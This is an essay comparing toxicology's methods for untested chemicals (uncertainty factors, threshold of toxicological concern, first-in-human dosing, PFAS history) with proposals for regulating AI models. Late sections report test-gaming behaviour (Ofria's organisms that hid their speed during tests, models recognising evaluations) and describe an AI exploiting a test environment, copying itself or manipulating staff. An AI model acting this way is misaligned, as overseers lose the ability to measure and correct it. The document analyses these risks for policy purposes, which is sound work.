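Toxicologists then divide the NOAEL by uncertainty factors. The default is 100, which is 10 for differences between animals and people multiplied by 10 for differences among people. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern* (Batke, Moradi Afrapoli and colleagues, 2021) treats the first 10, for rats, as the product of 4 for body size and 2.5 for other differences between the species. Toxicologists may also divide by 2 or 3 if a study covered only part of the animals' lives, or by 3 if even the lowest dose had an effect.

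The US Environmental Protection Agency can divide by a further factor of up to 10 when important studies are missing, such as tests of the substance's effects on reproduction. If the highest dose with no observed harm (the NOAEL) is 10 mg/kg, the default factor of 100 gives an acceptable daily dose of 0.1 mg/kg, and the full factor for missing data lowers it to 0.01 mg/kg. Using the full factor amounts to guessing that the missing study would not have found harm at less than a tenth of the doses already identified.

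The factors are conventions, and some differences between people can exceed tenfold. Kreutz, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing understanding of human variability through toxicokinetic modeling*, report that the activity of CYP2D6, an enzyme that breaks down many medicines, varies 60- to 100-fold between people. Sensitivity to a chemical need not vary as much, since the body may have other ways to remove it. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data*, which assesses the industrial chemical HFPO-DA, replaces the fixed factor for human differences with a range from about 2 to 42. In this assessment, using ranges instead of fixed factors only halved the acceptable daily dose, from 0.001 to 0.0005 mg/kg.

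All these factors divide a dose that somebody measured. For a substance that nobody has tested, there is no dose to divide.

### Deriving the threshold of toxicological concern

The threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) fills this gap with a dose taken from other chemicals. It is an intake below which toxicologists presume that an untested substance of known structure poses little risk. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*, set out the method for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The main thresholds come from work that Munro and co-workers published in 1996:

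1. They collected 2,941 no-effect levels from animal studies of 613 chemicals, including pesticides, medicines, food ingredients and industrial chemicals.
2. For each chemical they kept one value, from the most sensitive species, sex and type of effect. If the study had been fairly short, they divided its result by 3.
3. They sorted the chemicals into three structural classes, using 33 questions that Cramer, Ford and Hall had published in 1978. Class I contains simple structures that the body breaks down easily. Class III contains structures that give no strong reason to presume safety or that suggest toxicity, and Class II lies in between.
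4. In each class they found the 5th percentile, the dose that only 5% of the chemicals' no-effect levels fall below.
5. They divided that dose by the usual factor of 100.

For Class III, the 5th percentile was 150 µg per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing by 100 gives 1.5 µg/kg, or 90 µg a day for a 60 kg adult.

| Type of substance | Chemicals in Munro's data | Threshold, µg per kg of body weight per day | Threshold for a 60 kg adult, µg per day |
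|---|---|---|---|
| Class I | 137 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Class II | 28 | 9 | 540 |
| Class III | 448 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | separate analysis | 0.3 | 18 |
| Possible DNA-reactive mutagens or carcinogens | separate analysis | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

By construction, about one Class III chemical in 20 has a no-effect level below 150 µg/kg per day, so the threshold leaves a margin of less than 100 for that chemical. *Developing an internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)* (Arnot, Toose and colleagues, 2022) gives the range of no-effect levels in Munro's data as 0.005 to 7,203 mg/kg per day. The lowest, 5 µg/kg, is for the weedkiller haloxyfop-methyl. Someone who took in haloxyfop-methyl at the Class III threshold would therefore get less than the dose that did animals no harm, but with a margin of about 3.

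Only 28 of the 613 chemicals are in Class II, so that class's 5th percentile depends on the one or two most toxic. For this reason, EFSA advised assessors in 2012 to treat Class II substances as Class III, but a later expert workshop recommended keeping Class II. For 489 of the 613 chemicals, the chosen value came from rats. Several later studies using other data have arrived at similar thresholds, according to More and colleagues.

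### Lower thresholds and exclusions

Organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides, have their own threshold because they can interfere with an enzyme that nerves need. Kroes and co-workers found that, among chemicals that damage the nervous system, the 5th percentile for organophosphates was about ten times lower than for the others.

The threshold for substances that may damage DNA directly comes from a different calculation. Kroes and co-workers extrapolated from animal tumour data in a straight line down to a dose expected to cause cancer in one person in a million over a lifetime. Batke and colleagues cite an estimate that this is like using a safety factor of a million instead of 100. With a factor of 1,000, the threshold would be 2.5 µg/kg, slightly above the one for Class III. The 600-fold gap between the DNA-damage threshold of 0.0025 µg/kg and the Class III threshold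 of 1.5 µg/kg therefore comes largely from the level of protection toxicologists demand against cancer.

Assessors are not allowed to use the TTC for some groups of substances. Munro's data did not adequately represent inorganic substances, metals, proteins, nanomaterials, radioactive substances or organosilicon compounds, so the 5th percentile is no guide to their toxicity. The thresholds could also be too high for steroids, substances that build up in the body, and a few families of very potent carcinogens, such as those resembling aflatoxin, a mould toxin.

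These exclusions can make a large difference. When Batke and colleagues studied 137 carcinogens that do not damage DNA directly, leaving out 20 that build up in the body and five steroids raised the 5th percentile of the no-effect levels about 60-fold. The results for the remaining chemicals supported using the ordinary class thresholds. EFSA now allows assessors to apply the TTC to hydrazines, which it previously excluded, because only two of 57 exceeded a one-in-a-million cancer risk at the DNA-reactive threshold.

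### Using the threshold

An assessor must know the substance's structure and be able to estimate how much of it people consume. The estimate should cover heavy consumers, and infants and children often need a separate one because they eat more relative to their body weight. If enough toxicity data exist for an ordinary assessment, or if EU food law requires the company to supply them, the assessor must use those data instead.

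Suppose chemists find a by-product in a food additive, and heavy consumers take in 0.4 µg/kg per day. The assessor first checks the exclusions, then looks for signs that the by-product could damage DNA, using similar chemicals, any test results and at least two independent computer models. If the evidence points to DNA damage, the intake is 160 times the threshold for such substances. If the by-product is an organophosphate, the intake is also too high, because the threshold is 0.3 µg/kg. But if it is an ordinary Class III substance, the intake is well under the threshold of 1.5 µg/kg, and the assessor can conclude that harm is unlikely. When the intake is above the threshold, the assessor needs another method to decide whether the substance is dangerous.

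Sorting chemicals by structure can introduce errors. When Batke and colleagues ran 607 of Munro's chemicals through two widely used programs, the results differed from the original classification for 7% of the chemicals with one program and 11% with the other. Wrongly placing a Class III chemical in Class I would raise its threshold 20-fold.

Nicolas and colleagues compared the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) with animal data for 522 chemicals and found that it was lower than the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) for 520 of them. The TTC already includes a division by 100, but the NOAELs in the comparison were not divided. The result therefore shows that an intake at the TTC is almost always below a dose that animals tolerated, but not that it is 100 times below.

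The rule has saved a great deal of testing. In the mid-1990s, experts had to assess roughly 1,200 flavourings with little or no toxicity data, most of which people ate in tiny amounts. *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* (Serafimova, Coja and Kass, 2021) reports that by 2010 EFSA had used the approach to evaluate over 2,000 of the about 2,500 flavourings on the European market, and that another 400 needed more experimental data.

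### When the composition is unknown

An assessor can't put an unidentified substance in a structural class. For a mixture with unidentified components, More and colleagues allow the TTC only if there is enough information to rule out the excluded groups. The assessor then treats all the unknown components together as if they could damage DNA, so their combined intake must stay below 0.0025 µg/kg. If other evidence rules out DNA damage, organophosphates and carbamates, the Class III threshold applies instead.

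EFSA used the same low figure to set criteria for recycling plastic drinks bottles. A recycling process must remove enough contamination that, even in a bad case, people would take in less than 0.0025 µg/kg of contaminants per day. Regulators can therefore approve a process without a list of everything that might have been in the bottles. But the limit is 600 times stricter than the one for an identified Class III substance, and the approach works only if the process's ability to clean the plastic can be measured.

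### Read-across and tests on cells

Where a substance has close relatives that somebody has tested, toxicologists can use read-across, which means predicting its properties from theirs. Experts often do this case by case, but Beal and colleagues used an automatic version. For each untested chemical, a program finds the ten most similar tested ones and calculates

predicted value = Σ SᵢBᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

Here B is the logarithm of the concentration at which a tested chemical affects cells, and S is its similarity to the untested one, from 0 to 1, based on how many structural features they share. If there are only two tested relatives, one active at 10 micromoles per litre with a similarity of 0.8 and the other active at 1 micromole per litre with a similarity of 0.5, the logarithms are 1 and 0. The prediction is then 0.8/1.3, or 0.62, which corresponds to about 4 micromoles per litre. A weighted average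 always falls between its highest and lowest inputs, so this method can't predict that a new chemical will be more potent than all its tested relatives.

The concentrations came from ToxCast, a US programme that has tested thousands of chemicals on cells and biological molecules, recording nearly 1,400 kinds of response. Beal and colleagues took a low value, the 5th percentile, from the concentrations that had an effect. They then used a model of how the body absorbs and removes chemicals to calculate the daily dose that would produce that concentration in the blood. For example, if 1 mg/kg per day produces 4 micromoles per litre in the blood and cells respond at 2, the dose is 0.5 mg/kg per day. Dividing that dose by people's estimated daily intake gives the bioactivity-to-exposure ratio, which is 500 for an intake of 0.001 mg/kg per day.

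Chemicals that had no effect in any test were assumed to have one at 100 micromoles per litre, the highest concentration tested, rather than being called harmless.

Beal and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 448 chemicals, in which the dose derived from cell tests was lower than the dose from animal studies for 89% of the chemicals, and 100 times lower on average. Most of the exceptions were within a factor of ten. Organophosphates and carbamates were overrepresented among the exceptions, and the researchers suggested excluding these groups in future. Beal and colleagues then used read-across and computer predictions to fill gaps in the data, and obtained a protective value, meaning one lower than the dose from animal studies, for 95% of 1,042 chemicals. This comparison would not reveal whether the animals were a poor guide to people.

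The TTC is usually stricter than the cell tests. In Nicolas and colleagues' comparison, it was lower for 590 of 709 chemicals. Estimated exposure exceeded the TTC for 35% of the chemicals, while it exceeded the dose of concern from cell tests for 16%. Using the TTC first saves effort because only the chemicals whose estimated exposure exceeds it then need cell tests.

### "No data, no market"

The TTC lets a regulator do without tests when exposure is low. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, instead follows a rule of "no data, no market". A company may not make or sell a substance in the EU until it has registered it with data on its physical properties, toxicity, environmental effects and exposure. According to Germany's environment agency, this duty applies to each substance a company makes or imports in quantities of one tonne or more a year (Umweltbundesamt, 2020).

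The requirements grow with the quantity, in four bands that Labcorp's *Understanding Annexes VII-X* matches to annexes of the law. The list below gives one typical addition at each level:

| Tonnes per year | Annex | Example of what the company must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | VII | A test for mutations in bacteria |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | A 28-day study in animals |
| 100 to 1,000 | IX | A 90-day study in animals |
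| Over 1,000 | X | An extended study of reproduction |

As HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, explains, the requirements are cumulative. From ten tonnes the company must also write a chemical safety report.

Tonnage is easy to check, but it is only a rough measure of exposure. A thousand tonnes of a chemical that factories use up in sealed equipment may reach fewer people than five tonnes in a cosmetic. Tonnage also doesn't reflect how toxic the substance is. EU rules for food packaging are tied more closely to exposure. Serafimova and colleagues explain that a company need only show that a substance does not damage genes if very little of it passes into food. A food additive, which people may eat in large amounts, needs a full set of studies.

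Requiring companies to submit data does not ensure that the data are good. BMUV's *REACH Compliance*, a report for Germany's environment ministry, covers a screening of 1,932 registrations for substances made at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. In many cases where a standard test was missing, the company had supplied data on another substance, often through read-across, or a reason for leaving the test out. Either can be legitimate, and the report calls for closer analysis of these cases, but it concludes that the data need to improve. ClientEarth, an environmental campaign group, wants stricter requirements at registration. It also objects that the EU's chemicals agency does not name companies that break the rules, information that investors and the public could use to pressure them.

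### The TGN1412 trial

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men in a clinical trial in London received TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate T cells, a type of white blood cell. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. All six men suffered a cytokine storm, a massive release of the proteins that immune cells use as signals, and were in intensive care within 16 hours. They survived, but *Living in LALA land* reports that some had permanent injuries.

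The men's starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg had looked cautious. It was one five-hundredth of the 50 mg/kg a week that monkeys had tolerated for four weeks. Sims retraces the calculation in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*. Adjusting the monkey dose for body size gave an equivalent human dose of 16 mg/kg. The usual safety factor of at least 10 would have allowed up to 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160.

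A calculation based on how the drug works gives a very different picture. TGN1412 acts by binding to CD28, a receptor on T cells. For an antibody at concentration C, the share of receptors it occupies is roughly

C / (C + K)

where K is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. In Sims's figures, 0.1 mg/kg produces 18.7 nanomoles per litre in a man's blood plasma, and K is 1.88. The antibody would therefore occupy about 91% of the receptors. (*Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later measured 45% to 80%, which is still a large share.) The first dose of a new kind of immune stimulant was already close to the strongest effect it could have.

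Sims suggests that the first dose of a drug that activates this receptor should occupy less than 10% of the receptors, which requires a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg. The same reasoning underlies the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. Sims's figure is 100 times below the dose used, while Emens, Butterfield and colleagues (2016), in *Cancer immunotherapy trials*, put the safer dose 200 times below it. Reaching 0.001 mg/kg from the monkeys' dose of 50 mg/kg would have required a safety factor of 50,000, far larger than any in normal use.

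The monkeys had seemed an excellent choice. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the outer part of their CD28 receptor was identical to the human version in all 25 monkeys examined, and that the antibody bound to it about as well, although critics had suspected a difference after the trial. Emens and colleagues explain that the species differ in their T cells, because some human T cells keep CD28 after maturing in response to infections, while the corresponding monkey cells lose it. In the volunteers, those human cells released the cytokines. Laboratory rodents have few T cells that have matured this way, because they live in clean rooms and meet few infections.

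Tests on human blood cells had also missed the danger. The cells did not respond to TGN1412 in an ordinary culture dish. Researchers discovered after the trial that the cells respond only if they are first grown packed closely together, as they are in the body's tissues. But there had been some warning signs. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, notes that the monkeys had released moderate amounts of cytokines, and that TeGenero's own briefing for investigators mentioned a possible cytokine reaction. The trial staff gave the drug to all six men within a short time, and the first was already ill when the last received it.

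An expert group set up after the trial recommended giving new drugs to one volunteer at a time and taking a broader approach to calculating doses, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*. European rules followed in 2007. Under the current version, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), companies should calculate both the NOAEL and the MABEL. They may base the starting dose on either, or on the dose expected to have the intended effect, depending on how uncertain they are about the drug's target and the relevance of the animal tests. Healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose expected to have the intended effect. Companies must also set limits in advance on how fast and how far the dose can rise.

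Sims points out that a low first dose protects people only at the beginning, because a trial eventually has to reach active doses. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA publishes revised guidelines to reduce risk in first-in-human clinical trials*, the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline after another trial, in Rennes in 2016, left one volunteer dead and five in hospital.

The MABEL also covers only effects that somebody knows to look for. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, killed five people in a 1993 trial, although animals had tolerated doses 100 times higher. Attarwala reports that an initial examination of 43 patients who had taken it for two or four weeks found no liver damage. In the 1993 trial, the first patient fell ill in the 13th week. The drug damaged mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and *Beyond Body Weight* attributes this to a transport protein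 specific to humans. A starting dose calculated from the drug's effect on the virus would not have accounted for that damage.

### Replacing bisphenol A

Manufacturers have long used bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. As evidence grew that it can mimic the hormone oestrogen, many switched to close relatives such as bisphenol S and bisphenol F. These did a similar job because they had a similar structure, which was also a reason to expect similar effects on the body. Far fewer researchers had studied them, so a product could be free of BPA without being safer.

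*Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* reviews research on one possible harm, damage to egg cells. Of 27 laboratory studies of BPA with usable results, 26 found at least one adverse effect, as did 16 of 17 studies of the alternatives. These counts do not support the idea that the alternatives are harmless to egg cells, but they also do not show that the alternatives are as potent as BPA. Even among the BPA studies, concentrations varied enormously and are hard to convert to doses in people, and researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect.

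For BPA, the US Food and Drug Administration put the lowest dose known to harm animals at 50 mg/kg per day, which gave regulators a reference point. Seven of the laboratory studies found effects below the estimated equivalent of that dose, so the figure may be too high. The alternatives in the review had no widely established figure of this kind.

Read-across could have warned manufacturers before they switched. Companies often use it to argue that a new substance is safe enough to skip a test, but it can equally justify suspicion, because a close relative of a harmful chemical probably shares some of its effects unless tests show otherwise. Regulators can apply the same presumption by restricting a whole group of related chemicals at once. This risks banning some harmless ones, but it stops manufacturers from switching to another untested member of the group.

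## Whether toxicology's reasoning applies to AI models

Toxicologists make usable decisions about chemicals that nobody has tested, and several writers on AI policy want to borrow from them. The case for doing so is an argument by analogy. Default rules work tolerably well for untested chemicals, an AI model with unknown capabilities resembles an untested chemical, and so similar rules should work for models. The argument rests on five premises, which hold well enough for most chemicals but may not hold for models:

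1. Tested items form a reference class, a group from which one can infer the properties of an untested item.
2. Harm grows with a dose that somebody can measure and limit.
3. The item stays the same after its assessment.
4. The item does not react to being tested.
5. Ending exposure ends most of the harm.

Some methods can still work if one premise fails. The threshold of toxicological concern (TTC) depends on the first premise because its limits come from data on other chemicals. A cautious first dose in a drug trial depends on it much less, because doctors watch how the volunteer responds. But starting with a low dose would be pointless if harm did not depend on dose.

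### A threshold of concern built from a hundred models

Chemicals satisfy the first premise imperfectly. More and colleagues describe the 613 chemicals used to derive the TTC as likely to be found in commerce and as having good toxicity data, so they were not a random sample. But toxicologists have no general reason to expect the next food contaminant to be more toxic than all the earlier ones.

Suppose an evaluator wants a threshold of the same kind for hacking. The evaluator lets each of 100 models, 20 from each of five generations, attack an isolated practice network, and records each model's longest unsupervised run that produced no working exploit. This "no-effect running time" corresponds to the no observed adverse effect level. In these invented data, the first generation's times are spread evenly between 256 and 512 hours, and each later generation's times are a quarter as long as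 those of the one before.

Following the TTC recipe, the evaluator finds the 5th percentile, about 74 minutes, and divides it by 100 to get 45 seconds. The table applies both figures to the tested models and to four later generations.

| Generation | No-effect running times | Models below 74 minutes | Models below 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (tested) | 4 to 512 hours | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
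| 5 (tested) | 1 to 2 hours | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 6 | 15 to 30 minutes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 7 | 3.75 to 7.5 minutes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 8 | 56 to 112 seconds | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 9 | 14 to 28 seconds | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

If the new models came from the same population as the old ones, few of them would fall below the percentile. With N tested models and one new one, the chance that the new one ranks among the k lowest is k/(N + 1). For 100 tested models and k = 5, that is about 5%. The formula assumes that every ordering of the 101 models is equally likely, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Here the order depends on the release date, so the chance is 100% for every model in the sixth generation. Testing a thousand old models instead of a hundred would give a more precise estimate of the percentile, but it would not make the new models exchangeable with the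 old ones.

Dividing by 100 protects people for a while. If each generation shortens the no-effect time by a factor r, a safety factor F lasts for about log F / log r generations. With F = 100 and r = 4, that is 3.3 generations. By METR's more recent figure, the length of tasks that models can complete was doubling about every three and a half months. If no-effect times halved at that pace, a factor of 100 would run out in just under two years. Toxicologists' factor of 100 covers biological differences that will be much the same next year, whereas progress uses up the factor in the hacking example. Better scaffolds would use up more of it, because they would shorten the no-effect times of models already in the table.

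The example overstates the problem in one respect, because real generations overlap. Developers still release small, cheap models that are weaker than older large ones, and the percentile might be a reasonable guide for those. But analysts worry most about models that outperform all earlier ones.

Toxicologists' rules would forbid using the percentile for a model more capable than any in the evaluator's sample. They exclude metals and other poorly represented substances from the TTC, and the European Food Safety Authority once considered 28 chemicals too few to support a separate threshold for Class II. The evaluator's sample contains no models at all in the more capable model's category. Evaluators who followed the same rules would therefore give every such model a full assessment and use the percentile only for weaker ones.

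The European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers of the most advanced models skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm or know of any difference likely to increase the risk materially. This amounts to read-across, but only from stronger models to weaker ones. A model that was already on the market when the code appeared can serve as the reference without a full assessment if the developer knows it well and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If that older model has a dangerous ability that nobody has discovered, newer models with the same ability could get the exemption.

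Evaluators could also sort models into classes before testing, as toxicologists sort chemicals by structure. The computation used in training is an obvious basis because developers know it in advance. But PaLM's results showed that size is an unreliable guide to ability, and better data or training methods would keep changing which class a model belongs in.

### Dose and access

Toxicologists agree that dose matters but have argued for decades about what happens at low doses. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, a 2026 essay that draws lessons for AI from environmental health regulation, describes the main models. The linear no-threshold model assumes that any dose, however small, adds risk in proportion to its size. A threshold model assumes that doses below some level are essentially harmless.

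The choice of dose-response model can matter more than the data. Suppose 100 units of a substance give cancer to one animal in ten. A straight line from that result down to zero predicts one case in 10,000 at a dose of 0.1 units, or 30,000 cases in a country of 300 million people who all receive that dose. A model with a threshold at one unit predicts no cases. A study would need tens of thousands of animals to distinguish between the two models.

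With either curve, a regulator can make people safer by lowering the amount each person receives. A gram of poison shared among a million people may leave everyone far below a harmful dose. Sharing doesn't dilute access to an AI model, because each user gets the whole model. Suppose one user in a million has the intent and skill to carry out a particular attack with the model's help. The chance of having at least one such user is 0.1% with a thousand users, 63% with a million and over 99.99% with ten million. Restricting access lowers the risk, which is roughly proportional to the number of users when that number is small, but any number of users carries some risk. The linear model is therefore a better default than a threshold for rare attacks.

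The comparison with dose works better for slow, widespread harms. The essay's example is software that ranks job applicants and consistently places some people lower. A single ranking may do little damage, but the effect builds up as more employers use the software. An analyst could count the decisions and compare what happened to the people affected.

For other harms, analysts can treat permissions, tools and running time as the dose. They can measure and limit each of these, but cannot add them up into one number. For example, ten hours with a terminal may be more dangerous than a thousand hours without one. The TTC is also useful largely because many untested chemicals reach people in minute amounts. In the invented example, a model restricted to 45 seconds of unsupervised work would be safe for several generations but would have little practical use.

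### Changes after the assessment, and reactions to it

Chemists can say exactly when a substance has become a different one. Companies don't always check for such changes, as the changed catalyst at Moerdijk showed, but a regulator who approves a molecule knows what the approval covers. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a fixed product also lets regulators pool evidence. They can combine thousands of patients' experiences with a drug or a hip implant because the patients received comparable products. Users and other companies can alter an AI model's risks through further training or new scaffolds, so an incident involving one version may be poor evidence about another.

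One proposed fix is to require companies that build a model into their own products, as well as the original developer, to get regulatory approval. These companies decide which tools and safeguards the model gets. But they often have less expertise than the developer and no access to its confidential information, so they may be unable to produce the evidence a regulator would want.

Another precedent is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacture of copies (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025). AI models can be copied exactly, so manufacture is not a major concern. A second approval would be more useful for substantial modifications, but regulators would have to define "substantial" for systems that can gain a dangerous ability from a short program.

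A molecule also can't behave differently because somebody is testing it. Chemical tests can still mislead, as they did before the TGN1412 trial, but not for this reason. Some AI models can recognise a test, and a much simpler system can react to one without any understanding. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives an example from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made digital organisms reproduce faster. His system paused at each mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in an isolated environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

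Reproduction rates held steady for a time and then began rising again. Ofria found that the isolated environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing during the test. The procedure had deleted only the fast organisms that showed their speed during the test, so this behaviour evolved without any plan to deceive him.

The obvious fix is to make the test indistinguishable from ordinary use. This was easier to do with Ofria's organisms than it is with a model that has read about AI testing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest adding tests in realistic settings and methods that examine a model's inner workings. Toxicologists have never needed an equivalent of either to guard against a substance that is harmless only while it is being tested, so they can offer little advice here.

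### PFAS and harms that outlast exposure

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals that repel oil and water. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, food packaging and firefighting foam. *Research Progress in Current and Emerging Issues of PFASs' Global Impact* attributes their persistence in the environment to the same resistance to breakdown that made them useful. They also accumulate in the body, so exposure continues long after a factory stops making them, which makes the fifth premise false for PFAS.

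DuPont and 3M had early warnings. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence, according to the forever-chemicals essay. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* reports that researchers at 3M found two PFAS in fish in the 1970s. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) compared previously secret company documents with published research to understand the delay. The public did not have established evidence of toxicity until the late 1990s, about half a century after production began.

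Several writers see this history as a warning for AI. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences*, the environmental lawyer Rob Bilott discusses his nearly three decades of work against PFAS manufacturers. The hosts fear that AI, too, will become impossible to disentangle from society before anyone understands its slow and invisible harms.

The comparison is strongest on persistence. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but can't retrieve one that people have downloaded. Ending access also doesn't undo earlier harm, since a thief who used a model to steal customer records still has them. The essay recommends studying the US Superfund programme for cleaning up contaminated sites, although nobody can collect every copy of a model the way a crew can dig up contaminated soil.

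Toxicologists do not apply the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC), a default exposure limit, to substances that persist and build up in the body. The corresponding rule for AI would require fuller evidence before a developer released a model for download than before it offered the same model through its own servers, because the developer could correct a mistake in a model it hosted.

PFAS are a weaker precedent for dealing with unknown hazards, because for more than 35 years some companies had information that the public lacked. This history supports a duty to disclose test results more directly than it supports default limits for things that nobody has tested. A default limit would have made the most difference before 1961, when even DuPont's toxicologists had little information.

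### Approval before release

The best-known proposal for applying this kind of regulation to AI is an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On a podcast in October 2026, Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton argued that developers should have to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. He estimated that the work needed to persuade the FDA about a new drug costs roughly a billion dollars and said AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

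Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto. The company must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they need its permission. They explain that this works only if regulators can identify the product and the company, can see whether development and testing are taking place, and have tests that measure the danger.

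In drug regulation, most of what can go wrong is familiar. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so toxicologists have long experience of measuring liver damage and estimating its probability. TGN1412 and fialuridine caused harm that earlier testing had not predicted, but they were exceptions in a field with decades of records. For advanced AI, people may be able to list an event but not estimate its probability, and they may leave other events off the list entirely. Carpenter and Ezell borrow the name "Lucretius problem" for the tendency to assume that the worst harm so far is the worst one possible. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

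Supervision can be weak even in a mature regulatory system. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI regulator that relied on similar promises would have trouble finding out how a model's abilities had developed since approval.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless do not consider approval regulation impossible for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect drugs and remove them from the market. The government gained the power to block new ones only in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began to require proof that they worked. Each change depended on both scientific advances and political crises. AI regulators could start with lighter rules, such as incident reporting, and learn which tests should be legally required. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a society that learns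 from accidents may not recover from the first very large one.

Korzekwa objects instead that an AI with access to computers may cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. It might exploit a flaw in the test environment, copy itself or manipulate an employee. The product safety model, as he calls it, assumes that most harm happens after release, just as a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on the road. Regulators can therefore examine the finished product and send it back if it fails.

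Korzekwa's argument applies more to the simple version of product safety than to drug regulation. TGN1412 injured six people years before it could have reached a pharmacy, and regulators already oversee clinical trials because drugs can cause harm during development. In the United States, a drug needs an approved status before a company may study it in people. Korzekwa expects rules like those for product safety to be useful in combination with others. He argues that the risk to the public begins during development, so a regulator who waits for the finished model may be too late.

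Two proposals from 2025 would move the check earlier. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues for requiring a safety case, a structured argument that the model will be acceptably safe, before development starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would first require companies to notify the government of large training runs, and later to submit a risk assessment. Eventually they might need permission, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

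These proposals answer the objection about timing, but they make the problem of unknown capabilities harder. The risk assessment would have to include evidence about the capabilities the developer expects, and forecasts are least reliable for tasks that no earlier model could do. A regulator could still judge things that don't depend on a forecast, such as the developer's computer security and plan for testing the model during training.

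The politics of AI regulation in the United States are unsettled. In July 2026 the White House's departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). The same month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that government and industry might soon converge on a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

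Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas give the best reply to Carpenter and Ezell's worry about unlisted harms. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Llopis, Prastacos & Vonortas on Review Boards for AI* (2026), they argue that medical researchers never had a complete list of risks either. Researchers relied on review boards that applied ethical principles and built up precedents. The boards could deal with the gene-editing technique CRISPR, although nobody had foreseen it when the system began. The paper proposes similar boards for AI, which would replace fixed legal risk categories with a growing body of decisions.

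Precedents are another reference class, so they too become less useful when a new model differs from every earlier one. But a board can recognise that a case is unlike the precedents and ask for more evidence, whereas an evaluator who mechanically applies a percentile gets a number even when the model is unlike earlier ones. Boards also need time to gain experience, so a system that accommodated CRISPR over several years might struggle with models that change every few months.

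### The Red Book and what can be borrowed

American regulators once faced a problem much like the one facing AI evaluators. By the early 1970s, chemists could detect substances at parts per billion, and scientists had begun to suspect that low doses caused cancer. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, banned any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals at any dose. Federal agencies drew very different conclusions from the same studies because they used different assumptions, and both companies and campaign groups sued.

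Congress and the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the result, in 1983, was a report known as the Red Book. It separated risk assessment, the scientific question of how large a danger is and how sure anyone can be, from risk management, the decision about what to do. It divided the assessment into four stages:

- Hazard identification: can the substance cause harm?
- Dose-response assessment: how does the harm change with the dose?
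- Exposure assessment: how much of the substance do people receive?
- Risk characterisation: how large is the resulting risk, and how uncertain?

The Red Book also recognised that scientists would have to fill gaps with assumptions and should state them openly. A regulator who extrapolated to low doses along a straight line had to say so, and critics could then attack that assumption without disputing the animal study.

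AI developers often combine the two tasks. The same company chooses the tests, decides how hard to search for dangerous abilities, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. The forever-chemicals essay warns that outsiders may be unable to tell whether the choice of test determined the result in advance. Under the Red Book's division, one group would report that the model failed all the hacking tasks, how many attempts it had, and what the group assumed about better scaffolds. Another group would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

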